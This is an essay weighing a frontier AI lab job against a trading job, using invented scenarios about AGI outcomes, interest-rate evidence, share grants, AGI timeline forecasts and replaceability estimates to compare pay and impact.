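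In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Scott Alexander makes fun of the fear of an economy dominated by the owners of capital. He sees that economy as a narrow range of outcomes between annihilation and plenty. He thinks people would be fine even in that economy, because some of the new oligarchs would give money away. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has pledged 10% of his wealth, and a tenth of a galactic fortune would help a great many people. That relies on very rich people keeping promises to strangers in an unfamiliar world, so an engineer might reasonably want some savings as well.

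Alexander and L Rudolf L disagree about how likely the owners' economy is, but neither wants readers to respond by chasing money. L Rudolf L writes that he would be sad if his essay led someone to work in quantitative finance, and slightly sad if it led someone with an ambitious AI project to join Anthropic for the shares. Alexander argues that if these are the last years when a person can get rich, they are also the last when a person can change much. Both arguments concern W, the effect of the work on the world, and an engineer could accept them and still want to know what the pay is worth.

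### What interest rates suggest

Investors bet real money on the future, so market prices might show how likely they think AI is to bring great wealth or human extinction. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that people have little reason to save if they expect to be far richer or dead in ten years. If many people expected either outcome, they would save less, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract lenders.

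The simplest form of the argument is an equation called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, or the rate after inflation, and g is the yearly growth of consumption. ρ measures impatience and rises with the risk of extinction, while σ reflects how willing people are to move spending between years. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, the paper's definition of transformative AI that goes well, gives 31%.

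Real rates are far below that. On 23 July, the US government sold ten-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.438%, the highest at an auction of that term since October 2008 (Enna, 2026, *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.438%*). The equivalent market rate had been 2.06% a year earlier, and its long-term average is 0.99% (YCharts, 2026, *10 Year Real Treasury Rate*).

But the 31% rate assumes investors are certain of explosive growth. Suppose instead that they see a 30% chance that doom or bliss makes money useless within ten years, and would otherwise want 2% a year. They would then want about 5.7% a year, because money would still be useful to them in only seven cases out of ten. By the same arithmetic, July's 2.438% implies a chance of about 4%, or about 13% if the normal rate is 0.99% instead of 2%. The estimate depends heavily on which rate counts as normal. It also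 assumes that AI explains the whole difference from that rate, while Enna connects that day's rise in yields to tensions in the Middle East.

In an earlier version of the argument, Chow and colleagues said low 30- to 50-year interest rates meant either that transformative AI was unlikely for decades or that markets were badly underestimating it. An engineer who believes the second explanation has a reason to borrow at today's rates, or at least to save less.

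The link between growth and interest rates has decent support in ordinary times. Using inflation-linked bonds and forecasts covering 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that real rates tend to be higher when forecasters expect faster growth. But none of those forecasts was for growth of 30% a year, and the paper lists conditions under which the link could fail. Uncertainty about growth makes people save more in case they do badly, some people care mainly about being richer than their neighbours, and AI could introduce new products that keep everyone wanting more money.

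Bond markets have also moved in the opposite direction to what the simple version predicts. In a July 2026 revision of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term US yields fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mostly around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected AGI sooner.

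On the simplest model, investors responded to good news about AI progress by expecting slower growth or a smaller chance of doom or bliss. That would be odd, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. The gains might go mostly to people who own risky assets, leaving the households that buy safe bonds poorer and more eager to save. AI-driven profits might also go to wealthy families who save most of their income. Both explanations describe something like an owners' economy, in which people would have good reason to save more. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

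Maresca (2025) models that motive to save directly in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. If a household's wealth when AGI arrives determines how much AI labour it controls, people compete to accumulate wealth beforehand, even at poor returns. Interest rates still rise in his model. Low rates are therefore weak evidence against AGI arriving soon, and the engineer can't use them to divide the 30% between the outcomes.

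### The two offers under different beliefs

The example engineer sees a 30% chance of AGI during the four-year job. The table divides that 30% in two ways. All the figures are assumptions, and cash is assumed to keep its value after inflation in every outcome. The share multiple is the share price at the end of the job divided by the price at hiring.

| Outcome | Low-risk beliefs | High-risk beliefs | Usefulness of a dollar | Share multiple |
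|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 5% | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| Shared abundance | 10% | 10% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Owners' economy | 15% | 5% | 3 | 5 |
| No AGI yet | 70% | 70% | 1 | 0.5 |

With low-risk beliefs, a saved dollar is worth

0.05 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.70 × 1 = 1.17

and a dollar of lab shares at the hiring price is worth

0 + 0.10 × 5 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 5 × 3 + 0.70 × 0.5 × 1 = 2.70

The totals below come from applying these values to the lab's $1.2 million in cash and $1.2 million in shares, and to the trading firm's $3.4 million in cash.

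| | Low-risk beliefs | High-risk beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of a saved dollar | 1.17 | 0.87 |
| Worth of a dollar of lab shares | 2.70 | 1.20 |
| Lab offer | 4.64 million | 2.48 million |
| Trading offer | 3.98 million | 2.96 million |

The lab offer is better under the low-risk beliefs and worse under the high-risk ones, although the engineer's timelines are the same in both. If the chance of shared abundance stays at 10%, the two offers tie when the chance of an owners' economy is about 9%. In a 2022 survey that Chow and colleagues cite, the median AI researcher gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or something similarly bad. Even the low-risk beliefs are more pessimistic, since they put 5 of the 30 points, or 17%, on catastrophe. But the survey result doesn't divide the good outcomes between abundance and an owners' economy, and that division matters more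 here.

The lab job comes out ahead only because its shares pay off when the engineer needs money most. Their average multiple is 1.6 with low-risk beliefs and 1.1 with high-risk ones, both below the break-even multiple of 1.83. The assumed fivefold rise is also uncertain, because faster growth raises future profits but also raises interest rates, which makes those profits worth less today. Chow and colleagues therefore consider the effect of transformative AI on share prices ambiguous.

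The calculation also assumes that the engineer collects all four years' pay whatever happens. If AGI arrives halfway through and ends both jobs, the engineer has only two years' salary and half the shares. The low-risk totals become 2.95 million for the lab and 3.18 million for the trading firm, so the lab job is worth less in both cases.

Another weak point is that the calculation gives every dollar in the owners' economy a usefulness of 3, including the seven-millionth. Suppose instead that each doubling of savings is equally valuable within an outcome, with the same weights of 0, 0.2, 3 and 1. In both AGI outcomes where money has any use, the lab engineer ends up with $7.2 million and the trading engineer with $3.4 million, a gap of slightly more than one doubling. Without AGI, the trading engineer is ahead by slightly less than one doubling, with $3.4 million against $1.8 million. Because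 the chance of no AGI is 70%, the trading offer is better even with low-risk beliefs. The result would be closer if the engineer already had substantial savings.

Another advantage of cash is that the engineer can spend it before AGI arrives. If a saved dollar is worth only 0.87, it makes sense to spend more now, on a better home or time with family, until spending another dollar is worth no more than saving it.

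### Buying the shares without taking the job

So far the trading engineer has held only cash. But Google, which owns DeepMind, has been publicly traded for years, so someone with a trading salary can buy its shares. If the example lab is also listed and the engineer can buy $1.2 million of its shares on the day of signing, the trading job beats the lab job by $1 million in cash in every outcome, so the case for owning lab shares is not a reason to work at the lab. With low-risk beliefs, the totals are 5.81 million for the trading job and 4.64 million for the lab job.

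Most engineers can't do this on the first day, because they haven't yet earned the money. The lab's grant fixes the number of shares at the hiring price, while someone who invests each year's pay has to buy at that year's price, so the timing of any rise matters. In the next table, the trading engineer puts the extra $550,000 into lab shares at the end of each year, when the lab engineer's 3,000 shares vest. All figures are before tax.

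| Path of a $100 share | Trading engineer's shares at the end | Lab engineer's shares at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at $100 for four years, then jumps to $500 | $11.0 million | $6.0 million |
| Rises 50% a year, to $506 | $4.5 million | $6.1 million |
| Jumps to $500 in the first year and stays there | $2.2 million | $6.0 million |
| Falls to $50 in the first year and stays there | $2.2 million | $0.6 million |

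The trading engineer can buy at least as many shares as the lab grants if the price is below about $183 on each purchase date. The grant is therefore most valuable to someone who expects a large rise soon after joining and before the shares vest. An engineer who thinks the price will rise only when AGI arrives, several years from now, would do better to take the cash and buy shares with it.

The grant also limits the engineer's losses. If the price halves in the first year, the engineer can leave for a better-paid job and give up only unvested shares that have lost half their value. An investor who bought everything on the first day would already have lost half the money. But the lab can also end the job, and the engineer then loses the unvested shares even if the price has risen.

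Most outsiders can't directly buy shares in a lab that is still private, so a job there may be the only practical way to own them. The engineer then has to decide whether that lab has better prospects than publicly traded AI companies.

### Protection or concentrated risk

An engineer whose skills AGI would replace has good reason to own something that gains value when that happens. Lab shares could act as insurance against lost wages. An engineer at a trading firm needs that insurance just as much, and can get it by buying shares in several companies, including chip makers, without guessing which lab will succeed. Other people may want the same protection. Andrews and Farboodi cite Chen (2026), which gives hedging as one reason AI progress might raise share prices, in which case new buyers are already paying extra for the insurance.

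Lab shares are poor protection if AI disappoints or a rival gets ahead. A lab whose share price has halved may also cut jobs. If the example engineer lost their job after two years, with the shares at half price, they would have earned $600,000 in salary and have 6,000 shares worth $300,000, while two years at the trading firm would have paid $1.7 million. They would also be looking for work at the same time as many people with similar skills.

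A lab employee who is free to sell can reduce this risk by keeping only as many shares as they need for a particular purpose, such as covering basic living costs in an owners' economy. If that would take $1 million, and the shares would be worth five times as much in that economy as they are today, keeping $200,000 worth now would be enough.

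## How the expected date of AGI changes when work counts

The example engineer could spend four years at the trading firm, save, and then move to work they consider more important. But that plan makes sense only if the later work can still affect how AGI turns out, which depends on when AGI arrives. Suppose for now that the lab job is safety work and does some good.

### Current forecasts

The forecasts in the table below concern different events and differ by more than 20 years. The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Its latest figures are in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026). Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, gave his view in July in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* Metaculus's medians are from late July. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert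 panel in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI so good at research that a lab would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Wiblin | Fully automated AI research | Plausible in 2028, but could take until the mid-2030s |
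| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | Median October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Their forecast is the only one in the table made after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, though human researchers still control the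 process.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling each researcher's output. Larger training runs also drive progress, so software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if that matters as much as their labour, the labour has to speed up by the square of the software gain, or four to nine times. Cotra estimates roughly ten times, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. If the acceleration compounds, her naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything, within a year.

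Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from benchmarks give figures 33 to 41 times higher. If the real-world figures doubled every four months, as benchmark figures recently have, they would reach the current benchmark-based figures in under two years. Naam's case against a near date therefore depends on his other finding, that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly than the benchmark rate between June and October.

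In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that others are overreacting to METR's report. According to his *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Anthropic, a possible employer, told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* treated that prediction sceptically.

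The engineer's assumed 30% chance of AGI within four years is lower than the AI Futures Project's forecasts but higher than those of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.

### Why a nearer date favours starting now

The most important date for the engineer is the last one on which their own work could change the outcome. That date might come before AGI, if AI systems have already taken over the research, or some time after. The simplest assumption is that a year of safety work counts fully before AGI and not at all afterwards.

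Suppose a year of safety work is worth 1 if the engineer starts now, and 1 + k if the engineer first spends four years at the trading firm. If k is 0.5, the later work is 50% more productive. The next table covers AGI arriving in year 2, 10 or 25, with one date for each of the three bands in the engineer's timelines.

| AGI arrives | Probability | Years of work if the engineer starts now | Years of work after four years of earning |
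|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 30% | 2 | 0 |
| Year 10 | 40% | 10 | 6 |
| Year 25 | 30% | 25 | 21 |
| Average | | 12.1 | 8.7 |

Earning first is better if

8.7 × (1 + k) > 12.1

which requires k to be above 0.39. If the engineer came to think that the three dates had probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the averages would fall to 6.7 and 3.9 years, and k would have to be above about 0.72. Shorter delays are much easier to justify. With the original probabilities, a two-year delay needs a k of 0.20 and a one-year delay needs only 0.09.

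People get better at safety work by doing it, so k should include only what the trading job adds beyond that. The trading engineer would learn to build fast, reliable systems, but would miss four years of learning how frontier models behave and meeting the people who study them. Based on skill alone, k could easily be negative. The trading job's extra $2.2 million in cash is more likely to raise k, because the engineer could later afford to do unpaid research or join a nonprofit with low salaries. But it raises k only if the engineer would otherwise have had to do less useful work for the money. If a lab or a funder would have paid for the same research, the savings add little.

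### PhDs and personal fit

A PhD raises the same problem, except that the years go to training instead of earning. In early 2023, Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, argued in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines* that people focus too much on median dates. The Metaculus question he used had a median of July 2027, but forecasters gave AGI a 7% chance of arriving in 2027 and an 11% chance of not arriving before 2050.

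Lawsen then estimated how much value a career would keep if it started six years late. The forecasters saw a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, six years away, and a 9% chance that it already existed by the question's definition. Even if all work after AGI were worthless, the delayed career would keep 41/91, or 45%, of its value. The delay would therefore be worthwhile for anyone if it slightly more than doubled their impact. He also thinks such forecasts are unreliable and that people should spread their probabilities over a wider range of dates, which makes it even less sensible to plan around one date.

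For the example engineer, Lawsen's method gives almost the same answer as counting years. The engineer has a 70% chance of finishing the four years before AGI arrives, so k must be above 0.43. With the 60/30/10 probabilities, Lawsen's method requires a k of 1.5, compared with 0.72 from counting years. The methods differ because an early AGI removes the value of a whole career in Lawsen's method but only two years of work in the table. The higher figure suits an engineer who thinks two years of work just before AGI could matter as much as a long career in a slower world.

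Unlike a trading job, a PhD can produce useful safety research along the way. Lawsen compares it to an entry-level research job and mentions Collin Burns, who published a well-regarded paper in the second year of his PhD. If a four-year PhD produced research worth half as much per year as the lab job, the required k would fall from 0.39 to about 0.20. Some research careers require a PhD, so skipping it would mean a different career, which might be better or worse. But Lawsen thinks PhDs look weaker under very short timelines, partly because it is harder to work on the most advanced models in academia than in industry.

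Lawsen's main advice is to consider personal fit, meaning how well a person suits a path, before timelines. The example supports him in many cases. Under either set of probabilities, an engineer with a k of 1 should earn or train first, and one with a k of 0.2 should start now. The change in timelines alters the decision only for someone with a k between 0.39 and 0.72. A commenter on his post objected that shorter timelines still mean that a PhD must suit someone better to be worth doing. That's correct, and timelines matter a good deal for people whose fit is borderline.

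### Whether early work is worth more than late work

The discussion so far has treated every year of work before AGI as equally valuable. Another commenter thought this understated the urgency. The AI safety community was growing by perhaps 40% a year and might still be growing by 10% to 20% a year when the danger arrived. An additional person makes less difference in a larger field, and early recruits can bring in others. The commenter estimated that a year of work then was worth 3 to 10 times as much as one a decade later. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so 100 people working for one year would achieve far less than 10 people working for ten years.

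Lawsen accepted that this effect belonged in the calculation but gave several reasons why later work might be worth more. People working just before AGI will have a much clearer idea of what it looks like. Experienced researchers may become more useful as more newcomers join the field and need direction. Somebody who trains first gives up their most junior years, which are usually their least productive. Work done after AGI probably has some value, especially if "AGI" refers to one of the weaker systems that Metaculus asks about.

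The next table shows the k that would justify four years of earning under three assumptions about the value of a year's work. In the middle column, each year's work is worth 10% more than the same work a year later. In the last column, it is worth 5% more than the same work a year earlier.

| Chance of AGI at year 2 / 10 / 25 | Every year worth the same | Early work worth more | Late work worth more |
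|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 40% / 30% | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 0.72 | 1.56 | 0.43 |
| 5% / 15% / 80% | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

Valuing early work modestly more than later work changes the answer more than switching from the timelines in the first row to those in the second. The case for valuing early work more has probably weakened since 2023, because the field is larger and researchers can now study systems much closer to AGI than any that existed then. On the other hand, if AI takes over research, late human work could become worthless, however much the engineer has learned by then.

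### Planning for more than one date

Ryan Kidd, who co-leads the safety research training programme MATS, argued in 2023 that safety researchers should plan for the timeline where their expected impact is greatest, which may not be the most likely one. By this reasoning, someone who thinks AGI within five years is three times as likely as AGI in 20 years should still train first if they expect to do five times as much good in the slower world, where they would have time for it.

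This helps people who plan around their median date out of habit. But it relies on their guesses about what they could achieve in each future. A student who thinks only of research may conclude too quickly that they would be useless if AGI came soon, because policy work or public outreach might need less preparation. If everyone reached that conclusion, too few people would work on scenarios where AGI comes soon, and each additional person working on them would be more valuable.

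The commenter who stressed urgency therefore suggested that the community as a whole should lean towards short timelines. If AGI were equally likely to arrive within 10 years, somewhat later or much later, perhaps 70% of people should prepare for the first case and 15% for each of the others. A single engineer could use the same weights when calculating k. Weighting years 2, 10 and 25 at 70/15/15 instead of equally raises the required k from 0.37 to 0.64.

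Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, expects in his primer that AGI will either arrive within roughly five years or take much longer. This favours doing direct work first and earning or training later. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in year 4 or year 25, and k is 0.4. An engineer who starts now and never leaves gets an average of 14.5 years of work. Earning for the first four years gives the equivalent of 14.7. Working for four years, and then earning for four if AGI hasn't arrived, gives 15.9, because the engineer does some work if AGI comes early and still has 17 years at higher productivity if it comes late. The risk is that the trading firm might not repeat its offer in four years.

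Mowshowitz wants a plan to fit the time available if AGI arrives in 2027 and to include a fallback in case it takes longer. Four years of earning before any safety work would take too long for a 2027 arrival. Quitting without savings for a one-year push would leave the engineer without a fallback, unless they could easily find another job.

### How quickly a forecast can change

All these calculations use probabilities that may change while the engineer is still in the job. Nikola Jurkovic wrote *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* in December 2024, when his median for AGI was the end of 2027. He defines AGI as a system that can do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. On 12 February 2026 he moved the median to the end of 2029, because AI had affected the real world less than he expected. In an edit dated 17 November 2026 he returned it to around the end of 2027, assuming no deliberate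 slowdown, and gave METR's report as the main reason.

The two changes took less than two years. Someone who joined a lab on a four-year vesting schedule when Jurkovic first published would still own less than half of their shares. In February, four years of earning would have ended shortly after his median date, and by November, nearly three years after it.

Other forecasters have brought their dates forward as fast. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a lab's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the same three said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Then, after METR's report, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher fell from about 2030 to 2027. The group now believes AI has sped up progress by an amount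 that had less than a 4% chance of being reached by November under even the most aggressive version of their August model.

In 2024, Jurkovic told readers to apply to an AGI company directly instead of first spending a year at an irrelevant company for the credential. After moving his median date for AGI to 2029, he wrote that his recommendations still held. That makes sense, since both dates left too little time for long preparation to be worthwhile. He favours different work in his November sequel, *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026). There he wants most nontechnical people in AI safety to switch to work that could bring about a pause or a much slower pace within 6 to 12 months, such as lobbying California's government or persuading the labs. He recommends that technical people outside the labs measure AI progress and investigate incidents, and he wants lab staff to help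 them. He still wants some people to work on controlling the AI itself. An engineer who shares his view should ask how soon they would be useful in a lab job, because a year spent learning the company's systems could use up most of the time left.

Changing plans early helps only a little. If the trading engineer gets a year's warning that AGI will arrive in year 2 and immediately switches to safety work, they gain one year of safety work in that future, which lowers the required k only from 0.39 to about 0.36. The warning helps more if the final year before AGI is unusually important. Lawsen adds that people who learn their forecasts were too long only when AGI arrives can't switch in time, whereas someone who learns that AGI is further off still has time to train. This is a reason to lean towards the shorter dates when undecided.

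### For someone who doubts that AGI is near

Respectable reasons for doubt remain. Wiblin gives four, even though the evidence from the first half of 2026 shortened his own timelines by about a year:

- Nobody knows how many different skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without people.
- Current models may lack something essential, such as original insight or the ability to learn from few examples.
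- Training on tasks with checkable answers, such as coding, may not carry over to messier work.
- Automated researchers might still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

He also expects growth in computing power to slow around 2030, when the AI industry will already be taking a huge share of the world's chips.

The last row of the k table roughly describes a doubter, who sees a 5% chance of AGI at year 2 and an 80% chance at year 25. For this engineer, four years of earning or training must make later work 22% more productive to make up for the delay. Even an engineer who is certain that AGI is 25 years away needs a k of 0.19, because waiting uses up four of those years. Many four-year investments in skill could achieve gains of this size, so the doubter can choose between training, earning and direct work mostly on personal fit.

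The lab's pay is also worth less to an engineer who doubts that AGI will arrive, because the example assumes that the lab's shares lose half their value without it. An engineer who expects no AGI would need another reason to take the lab job, such as enjoying the work or thinking that today's AI systems already do enough good or harm to be worth improving.

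## How much difference one more engineer makes

If the engineer chose the trading firm, the lab would probably hire someone else. The timing calculations left this out and counted the full value of every year the engineer worked at the lab. The counterfactual impact of taking the lab job depends on what the other person would have achieved, and on how much any one worker matters in a company of several thousand.

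### The next candidate

*Replaceability* (2012) explains the basic point with a surgeon who would perform two life-saving operations a week, or about 4,000 over her career, if she worked from age 25 to 70. If she retires at 47, her colleagues work a little more until the hospital hires a replacement, and other surgeons save the 2,000 patients she would have saved.

In the simplest version of the argument, a worker's impact is their own output minus the next candidate's. If the example engineer would do 10 units of useful work a year at the lab and the next candidate would do 8, the engineer adds 2 units a year.

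The simple comparison between the engineer and the runner-up leaves out what the runner-up does instead. In his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) criticised this comparison because each hire sets off a chain of replacements. If the runner-up goes to a safety nonprofit and does 6 units there, and the nonprofit's second choice would have done 5, the engineer's decision adds one more unit. That second choice then takes a third job, and so on. The trading firm also has to fill the post the engineer turned down, which starts another chain.

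Todd went further and argued that these consequences usually determine which career is ethically better. Even someone who agrees would struggle to apply this claim, because nobody can follow such a chain beyond the first move or two.

Baseball statisticians handle a similar problem by comparing a player with a "replacement-level" one, who is only just good enough to make the team. Suppose a field has three equally important research posts, whose holders produce 10, 8 and 6 units of work a year, and the best person without a post would produce 5. If the top researcher leaves, moving the second-best into that post leaves another one empty. After the outsider fills the remaining vacancy, total output is 19 units, down from 24. The top researcher was therefore adding 5 units, not the 2 that separate them from the second-best.

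The shortcut's result depends on how broadly one defines the field. The weakest engineer any frontier lab would hire is probably much better than the weakest any software company would hire, so the example engineer looks less valuable when compared with the weakest lab hire.

### When an extra worker means an extra job

So far the number of jobs has been treated as fixed. In 2013 Paul Christiano suggested treating the whole chain as a small shift in a labour market. One more person willing to do a job lowers pay very slightly, so employers hire a little more and some other workers leave for fields that pay better.

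How far each side responds is its elasticity. Demand elasticity is the percentage by which employers increase hiring when pay falls by 1%. Supply elasticity is the percentage of workers who leave when pay falls by 1%. The average number of workers that one entrant adds to the field is

net new workers = demand elasticity / (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

For each entrant, either employers create a job or somebody else leaves, and the fraction is the share of entrants matched by new jobs. If both elasticities are 1, an entrant adds half a worker on average. If demand elasticity is 1 and supply elasticity is 3, an entrant adds a quarter of a worker on average, and three-quarters of a worker goes elsewhere.

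The quarter of a worker that one extra applicant adds is an average. Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan explains in 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) that if 1,000 extra applicants would change how many people an industry employs, one applicant has on average a thousandth of that effect. This holds even though most employers wouldn't notice one extra applicant and the chance that this particular applicant tips a decision is small.

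He also gives rough estimates for different kinds of field.

| Kind of field | Net new workers per entrant | His example |
|---|---|---|
| A rule limits the number of places | Close to 0 | Medical school |
| Skills transfer easily to other industries | Below 0.5 | Banking and consulting |
| Workers strongly prefer this field | Perhaps 0.5 to 1 | Charities |
| Employers can't find enough suitable people | Close to 1 | GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors |

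These are informed guesses. Economists rarely have the data to measure both elasticities for a single industry, and their results can differ widely. Sullivan estimated the supply elasticity of nurses to an individual hospital at 1.3 to 3.8, while Staiger and colleagues later put it at 0.1. With an assumed demand elasticity of 1, Sullivan's range implies 0.21 to 0.43 net new nurses, and the later figure implies 0.91.

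Frontier labs probably belong in more than one row. Anyone who could run a lab's computing clusters could also work for any large technology company. Few people have trained a frontier model, so a lab that loses one of them may not find another at any salary. The effect also has to be measured in the right labor market. Someone who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic adds a worker to Anthropic but none to frontier AI, whereas the example engineer would add one to frontier AI because they would otherwise work in trading.

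### Firms that hire everyone good enough

Kuhn points out in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that many firms don't hire to fill a fixed number of posts. He writes that Jane Street takes as many qualified people as it can find, so a new hire doesn't displace anyone. If a frontier lab hires this way, an engineer who joins increases its staff by one. Kuhn also gives the fraction above, but he uses it for the share of the gains that goes to applicants.

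Christiano replied in the comments that somebody still has to set the hiring standard. As more people enter finance, each one adds less profit, and firms gradually raise that standard. A new hire who displaces nobody today may still make the firm slightly pickier next year. Christiano therefore expected the net number of workers added per hire to be much closer to the ordinary market estimate than to one. Todd, commenting on the same post, put the usual range at 0.2 to 0.8.

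Christiano is probably right over several years, but the example engineer has reason to care about the short run. If AGI might arrive within four years and a lab takes two years to adjust its standards, that adjustment takes up much of the time in which the engineer's work could matter.

The market model treats all workers as equally good, while the baseball method fixes the number of posts. It's possible to combine them:

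impact = a − (1 − n) × b

where a is the engineer's output, b is the output of a replacement-level worker and n is the number of net new workers per entrant. If a is 10, b is 5 and n is 0.5, the impact is 7.5. An engineer no better than the replacement would have an impact of half their own output.

### The 2015 apology

By 2015 Todd thought people were taking replaceability too far. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* describes people who considered a harmful job and told themselves that someone else would do the harm anyway, and others who considered a job at an excellent nonprofit and dismissed the good they would do for the same reason. Both groups had noticed that their impact was smaller than it looked, but they were wrong to conclude that it was close to zero, because half of a large harm or benefit is still large.

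Todd gave three reasons why an employer can seldom replace a hire fully:

- It may find nobody else at the same salary.
- Its first choice is probably better than its second, and organisations that complain about hiring often see a big gap between the two.
- The person who would have taken the job is free to do something useful elsewhere.

The third reason is Todd's chain, which can also reduce the engineer's impact. If the runner-up for a safety post at one lab takes a capability post at another, the chain might do harm.

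In his comment on Kuhn's post, Todd denied that 80,000 Hours had ever told people their direct impact in a harmful career was zero. According to the 2015 article, however, the organisation sometimes suggested in its early days that direct impact was typically near zero, and used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. Todd apologised because the argument might have put people off high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself.

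He still thought the underlying argument was correct, and he advised asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you. A hiring manager at a lab may well answer honestly that the job has been open for eight months, or that three other people could start on Monday.

### From one worker to minutes of progress

Even an irreplaceable engineer is one person among thousands. A rough estimate of how much they speed up AI needs five assumptions:

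1. The lab employs 5,300 people, as Anthropic did in September.
2. All of them contribute equally to AI progress.
3. A 1% increase in labour raises the lab's output by 0.3%.
4. The lab supplies a quarter of all progress at the frontier.
5. Half of an entrant's labour is net new.

A year has 525,600 minutes, so one more worker saves the lab

(1 / 5,300) × 0.3 × 525,600 = about 30 minutes of progress a year

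For the frontier as a whole, the gain is a quarter of that, or about 7 minutes a year. Only half the labour is new, which reduces the gain to 3.7 minutes a year. Over the example's four years, the engineer would bring frontier progress forward by about 15 minutes.

The 0.3 is a guess, but other people's estimates are compatible with it. Cotra's view that doubling the pace of AI progress takes roughly ten times the research labour implies 0.30. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former lab researchers, who were asked to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee and thought 30 times as fast. They thought this 900-fold increase in labour might speed up progress by between 2 and 20 times, which implies an average of 0.10 to 0.44, but stressed how unsure they were. The first extra worker should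 also help more than the last of 900, since computing power becomes scarcer relative to labour as labour grows.

A smaller lab doesn't automatically give the engineer more influence. At a lab with 530 staff that supplies 2.5% of frontier progress, one more worker is a ten times larger share of the staff, but the lab contributes a tenth as much progress, so the result is still 3.7 minutes. Joining early helps if the lab later becomes important. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic çalışanlarının neredeyse tamamı artık milyoner* (2026). If it had 1,000, one more worker would have saved the lab more than two and a half hours a year.

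The next table changes the other assumptions. All the inputs are invented.

| Case | What changes | Frontier progress gained per year of work |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary worker | Nothing | 3.7 minutes |
| Star researcher | Does the work of 50 people, 80% of it net new | About 5 hours |
| Lab short of computing power | 1% more labour raises output by only 0.1% | 1.2 minutes |
| Lab short of staff | 1% more labour raises output by 0.6%, and 80% of the labour is net new | 12 minutes |

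The star matters most. Fifty may not be too high, since Meta agreed to pay Matt Deitke roughly 100 times as much per year as the example lab offers. But Meta was paying for an advantage over its rivals, which could be worth a lot to the company even if the same ideas would have appeared elsewhere a few months later.

The second assumption is clearly wrong, because salespeople and accountants do little to advance research directly. If only technical staff count, and they make up 56% of the lab, the figure for an ordinary worker rises from 3.7 minutes to 6.6. Under the combined formula, an engineer twice as good as the replacement-level worker would add about 11 minutes instead of 3.7.

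### What the average leaves out

An average of 3.7 minutes per engineer could mean that 1,000 engineers each save about that much, or that 999 save nothing and one makes a discovery that saves two and a half days. Research probably falls somewhere between these cases, and engineers can't tell in advance how much they will save. Someone who expects to keep existing systems running should put less weight on the rare discovery than someone who expects to design new training methods.

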